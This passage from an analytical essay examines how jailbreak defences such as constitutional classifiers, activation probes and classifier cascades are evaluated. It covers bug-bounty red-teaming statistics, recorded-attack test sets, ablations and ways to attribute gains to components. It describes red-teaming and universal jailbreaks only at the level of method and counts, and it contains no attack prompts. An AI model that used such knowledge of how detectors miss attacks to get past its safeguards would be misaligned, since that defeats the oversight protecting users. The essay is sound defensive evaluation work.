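| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals contain the average rate over all the campaigns, 12.4 per million. If the last-generation and final systems were equally robust, red-teamers would still find at least 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system about 15% of the time, mainly because they sent it far more queries.

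The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all the systems had the same vulnerability rate, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but almost no evidence of how they rank against each other.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. Poisson intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently, but a red-teamer who finds a working idea may submit several versions of it. Queries aren't equal units of effort either, since one person may plan for days and another may send thousands of small variations. The campaigns also differed in several other ways:

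- **Protected model.** The last-generation system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference between the first two models matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.
- **Questions.** Before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight target questions. It also gave red-teamers test questions with their grading rubrics, which improved the quality of submissions.
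- **Bounties.** The maximum payment rose, and the team moved more of the reward towards attacks that worked on nearly every question.

Better guidance and higher payments should make vulnerabilities easier to find, so these changes may hide some of the improvement in the later systems. The new questions could have made vulnerabilities either easier or harder to find. The count also misses universal jailbreaks for the cascade that experts outside the bounty programme found with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme found no jailbreak that got the cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model.

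The time needed to find a vulnerability is another possible measure, but it also has problems. The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to attack. The times are also the red-teamers' own estimates.

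These results support the claim that all four systems are hard to break, but they are too noisy to show whether a static metric can distinguish between similar defences. Suppose one defence has a true rate of 10 vulnerabilities per million queries and another has a rate of 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 4.6 million queries for each defence, more than six times the largest campaign. If two probes' static attack success rates differ by half a percentage point, their true vulnerability rates may well be closer than those in this example.

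The published data also lack the static scores needed for the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues tested individual classifiers and their combinations on recorded attacks, but they don't give a static score for each of the four complete systems on one common set. Static and live results can't be converted into each other either, because the static tests count single answers and the live tests count strategies that work repeatedly.

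A proper validation would score many defences on the same recorded attacks, then give equally skilled attackers the same budget against each defence. This is rare even where adaptive testing has become common. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), one class of prompt-injection defences still had no standardised, independent adaptive test covering several systems and kinds of attack.

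### What a fixed set is good for

Static tests remain useful because they give a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, provided the attacks are known or easy to rediscover. If a recorded attack succeeds 40% of the time on a set of questions, an attacker who knows it can reuse it and do at least that well on the same questions. Static tests give no upper limit, so a high success rate is more informative than a low one.

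In *AutoDojo*, the static attack already defeated the weaker defences, so finding their weakness required no adaptive attack. In a few of these cases, the generated attacks succeeded less often than the static one. Adaptive attacks aren't always the strongest, so evaluators who run both kinds of attack should report whichever does better against each defence.

Recorded attacks are also easy to reuse. Once a group has the exchanges and the detector's scores, it can test a new threshold in seconds, and other researchers with the same data can check the result. Researchers can't repeat a red-teaming campaign in the same way, because the participants have learned from the first round and the system may have changed.

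This repeatability makes static sets especially good at catching regressions, changes that accidentally make a defence worse. Suppose a developer updates a classifier and scores both versions on 7,000 recorded attacks. The new version misses 30 attacks that the old one caught, and catches 10 that the old one missed. Its TPR has fallen by less than 0.3 points. McNemar's test, which Young also used to compare guardrail models, considers only the attacks on which the two versions disagree:

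χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.2% of the time. As with the bootstrap, similar prompts from the same red-teamer make the result look more certain than it is. Even so, no affordable live campaign could detect such a small change. Developers can use the same pairing to compare single components.

If the protected model changes too, the recorded responses in a regression test come from the old model, while a probe needs activations from the new one. The developer therefore has to send the recorded prompts to the new model and grade its answers again. Attack success may then fall because the new model refuses more of the old prompts, even if the detector has become worse.

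## Assigning results to the components of a defence

A component is one separable part of a defence, such as a stage of a cascade, a training loss, or an ensemble that combines the scores of several detectors. A group without red-teamers can test a component by running two versions of a system, identical except for that component, on the same recorded attacks. The difference between their results is better evidence about the component than an overall score for the complete defence.

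### Why absolute figures do not transfer

If 2% of recorded attacks succeed against one defence and 5% succeed against a defence in another paper, the first defence isn't necessarily better. The two studies may also differ in:

- the protected model, which refuses some attacks by itself
- the attack set, which may include many attacks that never worked on any model
- the benign set used to find the threshold
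- the false-positive rate (FPR) that the threshold allows
- the grader, and how much detail it requires before an answer counts as harmful
- the context length, since some detectors miss in a long text what they would catch in a short one

Cunningham and colleagues limited the recorded exchanges in their component tests to 20,000 tokens. The same probe might do worse in a study that includes longer attacks.

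Wang and colleagues show how much the protected model matters. They put the same guardrails around two open models, Llama 3 8B and the less safety-trained Vicuna 13B, and averaged the attack success rate over nine kinds of attack:

| Guardrail | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 62.3% |
| GuardReasoner, reading the prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| WildGuard, reading the prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% |
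| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 41.1% |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 63.9% |

WildGuard and GradientCuff look equally good on Llama but are more than 22 points apart on Vicuna. GradientCuff and GradSafe both use the protected model's gradients, and Wang and colleagues attribute their decline on Vicuna to its weaker alignment. The published average for Vicuna without a guardrail is 64.9%, but the mean of the nine underlying rates is 62.3%.

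The detection rate of a guardrail that reads only prompts doesn't depend on the protected model. WildGuard let through 79.7% of the same 315 Bengali attack prompts whether it protected Llama or Vicuna, but the attack success rate was 4.4% with Llama and 18.7% with Vicuna. GradientCuff, by contrast, let through 5.8% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet when it protected Llama and 35.1% of the same prompts when it protected Vicuna.

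A defence's results also depend on the model that runs it. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu et al., 2026) presents a defence in which a language model compares prompts and answers with a growing library of known jailbreaks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini as that model, detection fell from 93.9% to 87.8%. The share of missed attacks therefore doubled, from 6.1% to 12.2%, although the paper describes the performance as consistent.

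### When a difference transfers

If two versions of a system share the same protected model, attacks, harmless exchanges and grader, differences in these can't explain a difference in the versions' results. That difference may also carry over to a new setting better than the individual scores do. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the average success rates of the 13 guardrail configurations changed a great deal between Llama and Vicuna, but the rank correlation between the two models was 0.88. GradientCuff and GradSafe each dropped four places, and no other configuration moved more than two.

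In that exception, the difference doesn't transfer because the component depends on something that has changed. Differences between probes may not transfer either, because probes read the protected model's activations. A group that finds one probe design better than another on an open model has good reason to try the better one on a different model, but has to measure the gain again.

The size of a gain also depends on how much room there is to improve. A component that halves missed attacks gains 10 points if the old system missed 20%, and 1 point if it missed 2%. Reporting the relative reduction helps, but this can also vary between models. GuardReasoner cut the average attack success rate by 43% on Llama and by 75% on Vicuna, partly because one multi-turn attack, which GuardReasoner hardly affected, made up a much larger share of the successes on Llama.

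Finally, a component may solve a problem that is common in one kind of traffic and rare in another. When He and colleagues tested their probe on open-weight models, it beat the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* on both chemical-weapons requests and general high-stakes conversations, but by much less on the latter. According to the figures in their text, the gain in log-space AUROC was 4.0 points on the chemical-weapons requests and 0.6 on the general conversations for Llama 3.1, 7.9 and 1.1 for Qwen3, and 1.6 and 0.3 for Gemma 2. They suspect the gain was smaller because the general conversations were shorter, averaging about 300 tokens against about 3,000 for the weapons-related ones, and because harm was defined more loosely.

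### The fortyfold fall in cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set the cost of the last-generation system, with its separate input and output classifiers, to 100. On that scale the exchange classifier costs 150, the cascade of two classifiers 27.8 and the final system 3.5. The total reduction is 150/3.5, or about 43-fold, but it comes from several changes:

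| System | Relative cost | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | |
| Updated classifier on all traffic | about 50 | 3-fold |
| The same, behind a smaller language model | 27.8 | 1.8-fold |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 7.9-fold |

The paper reports that the change to a cascade reduced compute 5.4-fold and that the updated second-stage classifier alone accounts for a 3-fold reduction. The compute figure of 50 and the 1.8-fold reduction follow from those two numbers. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the 5.4-fold reduction therefore comes from a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, which would have saved compute without a cascade.

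The simple compute formula for cascades predicts a 2.3-fold reduction for the first stage, but the paper reports 1.8-fold. Longer routed exchanges would raise compute, but they would also lower the first stage's share of it to about 60%, and the paper reports 77%. For the final system, the formula predicts compute of 2.75 and the paper reports 3.5. In both cases, the reported compute is about 1.3 times the prediction, which suggests a common cause. The figures would agree if the updated classifier's compute were about 64 on this scale instead of 50.

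The final system doesn't contain the smaller language model, so none of its parts accounts for the 1.8-fold reduction. A developer who already runs the updated classifier on all traffic would go from 50 to 3.5 by adding the probe, a reduction of about 14-fold. For a developer who still runs the last-generation system, switching to the final one would give a reduction of about 29-fold. The reduction is 43-fold only when compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems in the paper.

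The 3.5 figure is a percentage of the compute used by the last-generation system, not by the protected model. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% of what the model uses. This is plausible because the 2025 classifiers added 23.7%, according to Sharma and colleagues, and 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The match is only approximate because the last-generation system in the 2026 paper is a rebuilt version that protects a different model.

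### The fall in refusals

The headline result is a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but with the rebuilt last-generation system as the baseline, the fall is only from 0.073% to 0.050%. About 93% of the headline reduction therefore comes from the difference between the 2025 system and its rebuilt version, and cannot be attributed to any component introduced in the 2026 paper.

The exchange classifier accounts for the remaining reduction, bringing the refusal rate down to 0.038%. The rate barely changed with the cascade and rose again in the final system, which uses the probe and the ensemble. These figures suggest that the probe saved compute but didn't reduce refusals.

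Even this attribution is uncertain because the systems did not run on the same traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured production refusals in the first week after each deployment, but the final system's figure comes from a month-long trial alongside the live service. They could have isolated the probe's effect, without needing any attackers, by scoring the same week of traffic with both the cascade and the final system.

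### Static tests of the probe

Cunningham and colleagues ran controlled comparisons for the probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They changed one part of the probe's design at a time and tested each version on their roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges, at an FPR of 0.1% on WildChat.

The training loss deals with a problem specific to detectors that score a text as it grows. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same innocent question and only one becomes harmful. An ordinary loss penalises a low score on that opening in the harmful exchange and a high score in the harmless one, so it pushes the score towards 50%, although the opening is harmless in both. The new loss weights the tokens differently:

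loss for an exchange = Σ wₜ × (loss at token t), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's logit at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a constant, set to 1, that controls how heavily the loss weights positions with high logits. For an exchange with three scored positions and logits of −3, −3 and 2, the weights would be about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the penalty falls on the one position with a high logit, which matches deployment, where a single flag ends the answer.

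The tests separate the effect of this weighting from that of the averaging, or smoothing:

- With neither, the most attacks succeeded. Adding either one lowered the success rate, and using both lowered it further.
- Two losses that take the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole text did worse than the weighted, smoothed loss. Sharma and colleagues had introduced them for a separate output classifier.
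- A smoothing window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.
- A probe on all layers had the lowest success rate, about 1.4%. Probes on fewer layers did consistently worse.

Testing all four combinations of weighting and smoothing is better than removing one at a time from the final design, because it shows that each also helps without the other. The paper plots most of the success rates without listing them, so readers can only estimate the size of each effect. The 1.4% would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 1.7% even if every attack were independent. Small differences between variants may be noise unless the researchers compare results attack by attack on the same set.

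The researchers also use the same exchanges to compare several windows and losses, so the lowest rate among them is likely to be slightly lower than it would be on new exchanges. Keeping these red-teamers' work out of the training data prevents the probe from memorising their attacks, but the researchers can still choose settings that happen to suit this set.

### Static tests of the ensemble

On the same attacks, the best probe did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which the team had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the larger classifier did best, and substantially better than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers gave only a modest gain.

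Cunningham and colleagues explain this by comparing how the detectors rank the attacks. The Spearman rank correlation between the probe and the larger classifier was lower than that between the two external classifiers, so the probe seems to respond to different signs of an attack.

The paper's evidence doesn't fully establish this explanation. A low correlation is useful only if both detectors are good, because a detector that gave random scores would have a correlation near 0 with any other and would add only noise. The probe does well alone, but it is also better than the smaller external classifier, so part of its advantage as a partner may come from its higher accuracy rather than from making different mistakes. A fairer control would pair the larger classifier with a second classifier about as accurate as the probe.

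The team tuned each pair's weights on the test set, although equal weights did almost as well for the ensembles that include the probe. The tuning gave the two external classifiers their best possible result on this set, and they still did worse, so it matters more for the exact success rate than for the ranking of the pairs. A group that repeats the test can avoid tuning on the test set by fixing equal weights in advance.

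### A plan for a group without red-teamers

A static test of a component needs a claim specific enough to be disproved with recorded data. The table lists such a claim for each main part of a system like Anthropic's. TPR is the true-positive rate.

| Component | Claim | Comparison | Held fixed | Metric | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | Reading prompt and answer together reveals attacks that separate readings miss | One exchange classifier against an input and an output classifier | Classifier size, training data, FPR of each complete system | TPR at 0.1% FPR, with a separate figure for disguised answers | No gain on disguised answers |
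| First stage | It routes nearly every attack that the second stage would catch | Cascade against the second stage alone | Second-stage classifier and its threshold | First-stage TPR at a stated routed fraction | The cascade loses many attacks that the second stage catches alone |
| Second stage | A new classifier separates suspicious exchanges better | New against old classifier, on routed exchanges only | First stage and routing threshold | TPR at a fixed FPR among routed exchanges | A gain on all traffic but none on routed exchanges |
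| Probe loss | The new loss catches more attacks | The same probe trained with each loss, several times | Layers, training data, smoothing, benign set | Paired difference in TPR at 0.1% FPR | An interval that includes zero, or equal differences between training runs |
| Ensemble | Two detectors do better together because their errors differ | Probe plus classifier against each alone and against two equally good classifiers | FPR of each combination, weights fixed in advance | Paired difference in TPR at 0.1% FPR | Two similar classifiers gain just as much |

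The first row includes classifier size because the classifiers in Anthropic's live comparison differed in size. The last-generation system classified answers with a small internal model, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5 for both prompts and answers. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement credited to classifying prompts and answers together may come from using a larger model on the answers. Testing an output classifier of the same size on recorded attacks would be enough to separate the two effects.

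The FPR also has to be the same on both sides of the comparison. Chang and colleagues report 93.9% detection for their system and 72.0% for Llama Guard 4 with the same protected model, but their system flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts and Llama Guard flagged 0.1%. A better design may explain most of the gap in detection, but some of it could come from flagging more prompts overall.

### Comparing two probes on the same attacks

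To illustrate the probe-loss row with invented numbers, suppose a group has 2,000 recorded attacks, 50 from each of 40 red-teamers. It trains one probe with an old loss and another with a new loss, and sets each probe's threshold to give an FPR of 0.1% on the same harmless exchanges.

| | New probe flags | New probe misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe flags | 1,800 | 50 | 1,850 |
| Old probe misses | 90 | 60 | 150 |
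| Total | 1,890 | 110 | 2,000 |

The new probe has a TPR of 94.5% and the old one 92.5%. On the 140 attacks where the probes disagree, McNemar's test gives:

χ² = (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 11.4

If the probes were equally good and the attacks independent, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. But one person's attempts tend to be alike. Sorting the disagreements by red-teamer gives a different picture:

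| Red-teamers | Flagged only by the new probe | Flagged only by the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 45 | 0 |
| 15 people | 3 each | 0 |
| 10 people | 0 | 5 each |
| 14 people | 0 | 0 |

One person accounts for half of the new probe's extra detections. Without that person, the old probe is slightly ahead, by 50 attacks to 45.

To account for this, the group can bootstrap by person, drawing 40 red-teamers with replacement and including all 50 of a person's attacks each time that person is drawn. The 95% interval for the difference in TPR then runs from about −1.8 to 7.5 points. Resampling single attacks would give about 0.8 to 3.2 points and wrongly rule out zero. A simpler check is to count the people for whom each probe does better. The new probe has the higher TPR on the attacks of 16 people and the old one on those of 10, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about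 a third of the time.

The new loss may still be worth using because it catches one red-teamer's technique that the old probe nearly always missed, and other attackers could use the same technique. The data don't support the claim that it catches more attacks in general. Testing more red-teamers would help to settle that, unlike collecting more attempts from the same 40.

Even an interval that excluded zero would apply only to these two probes. Training the same design twice with the examples in a different order also produces probes that disagree on some attacks. The group therefore needs to train several probes for each loss before it can attribute the difference to the loss. This is practical because a linear probe takes little compute to train, and Cunningham and colleagues trained many variants at once on the same freshly computed activations.

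### Counting detections stage by stage

When a defence has several stages, a total detection rate hides which stage did the work. Chang and colleagues give the figures needed to separate them for three defences that check both prompts and answers. They used only attacks that had drawn a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B, an open model. If m is the share of attacks that the input stage misses, and d is the share of those missed attacks that the output stage catches, then

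overall detection = (1 − m) + m × d

| Defence | Input stage misses (m) | Output stage catches (d) | Added by output stage (m × d) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 1.7 points | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 5.6 points | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 2.2 points | 88.5% |

GuardrailAgent's output stage has the highest catch rate, but Llama Guard's output stage adds more than twice as many points because its input stage misses more attacks. Chang and colleagues call their output stage effective secondary protection, but measured by points added, nearly all of the protection comes from the input stage.

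The catch rates also can't be used to rank the output stages, because each one faces a different set of attacks. GuardrailAgent's output stage receives only the 13.7% of attacks that its input stage missed. AutoDefense, which checks only answers, caught 47.3%, but it was tested on every attack, including the easy ones. To compare output stages, researchers would have to run each one on all the recorded answers.

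This kind of accounting can also expose errors. In the main results of the same paper, Llama Guard's detection rate with GPT-3.5 is 69.4% at the input stage but 69.1% overall. The overall rate counts attacks flagged by either stage, so it can't be lower than the input rate on the same data. The two figures may come from separate runs.

For a cascade, the record for each attack should show whether the first stage routed it, whether the second stage flagged it, and whether the final answer was harmful. Suppose 1,000 recorded attacks give these results:

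| What happened | Attacks | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| First stage did not route the attack | 30 | 15 |
| Second stage read the exchange and passed it | 40 | 10 |
| Second stage flagged the exchange | 930 | 0 |

The second stage misses more attacks than the first, but the first stage's misses lead to more harmful answers, because in this example the model refuses or gives a useless answer to most of the attacks that the second stage passes. A perfect second stage would prevent 10 of the 25 harmful answers, so the developer has more to gain from improving the first stage, even though it misses fewer attacks.

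### Why component gains need not add

Suppose an input classifier alone catches 900 of 1,000 attacks, an output classifier alone catches 850, and the two together catch 950. The separate results add up to 1,750, which is more than the number of attacks, because 800 attacks trigger both classifiers. The credit each one gets depends on the order in which the researcher adds them:

| Order | Credit to input classifier | Credit to output classifier |
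|---|---|---|
| Input classifier first | 900 | 50 |
| Output classifier first | 100 | 850 |
| Average of both orders | 500 | 450 |

Sharma and colleagues added their output classifier last, after the input classifier had cut the success rate of red-teaming prompts to 2%. Its contribution therefore looks minor, and they give no result for it alone. On held-out attacks in the same paper, output classifiers did better than input classifiers, so the output classifier might have received most of the credit if they had added it first.

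When either of two classifiers can block an exchange, false positives from both count towards the defence's FPR. If each flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges alone, together they flag up to 0.2%. To return to 0.1%, the developer has to raise at least one threshold, which may lose some of the 950 detections. If a comparison leaves both thresholds unchanged, the extra detections attributed to the added classifier come partly from a higher FPR.

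In a cascade, improving both stages can raise the TPR by more than the sum of the gains from improving each alone, because an attack is caught only if the first stage routes it and the second flags it. Suppose the first stage routes 90% of attacks and the second flags 80% of those it receives, for a system TPR of 72%. Raising the first figure to 95% gives 76%, a gain of 4 points, and raising the second to 90% gives 81%, a gain of 9. Making both changes gives 85.5%, a gain of 13.5. The effect is small here but much larger when one stage is poor. If the first stage routed only 10% of attacks, the same improvement to the second stage would gain one point.

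Averaging a component's contribution over all orders gives its Shapley value, and the components' Shapley values always add up to the total. Calculating them requires a result for every combination of components, which means 32 versions of a system with five. On a static set, a group can do this for detectors by saving each detector's scores once and computing every combination from them, with a new threshold for each combination. If the group can test only a few versions, it can remove each component in turn from the complete system to see whether the system still needs it. In the example with two classifiers, removing the input classifier loses 100 detections and removing the output classifier loses 50, although each catches at least 850 attacks alone.
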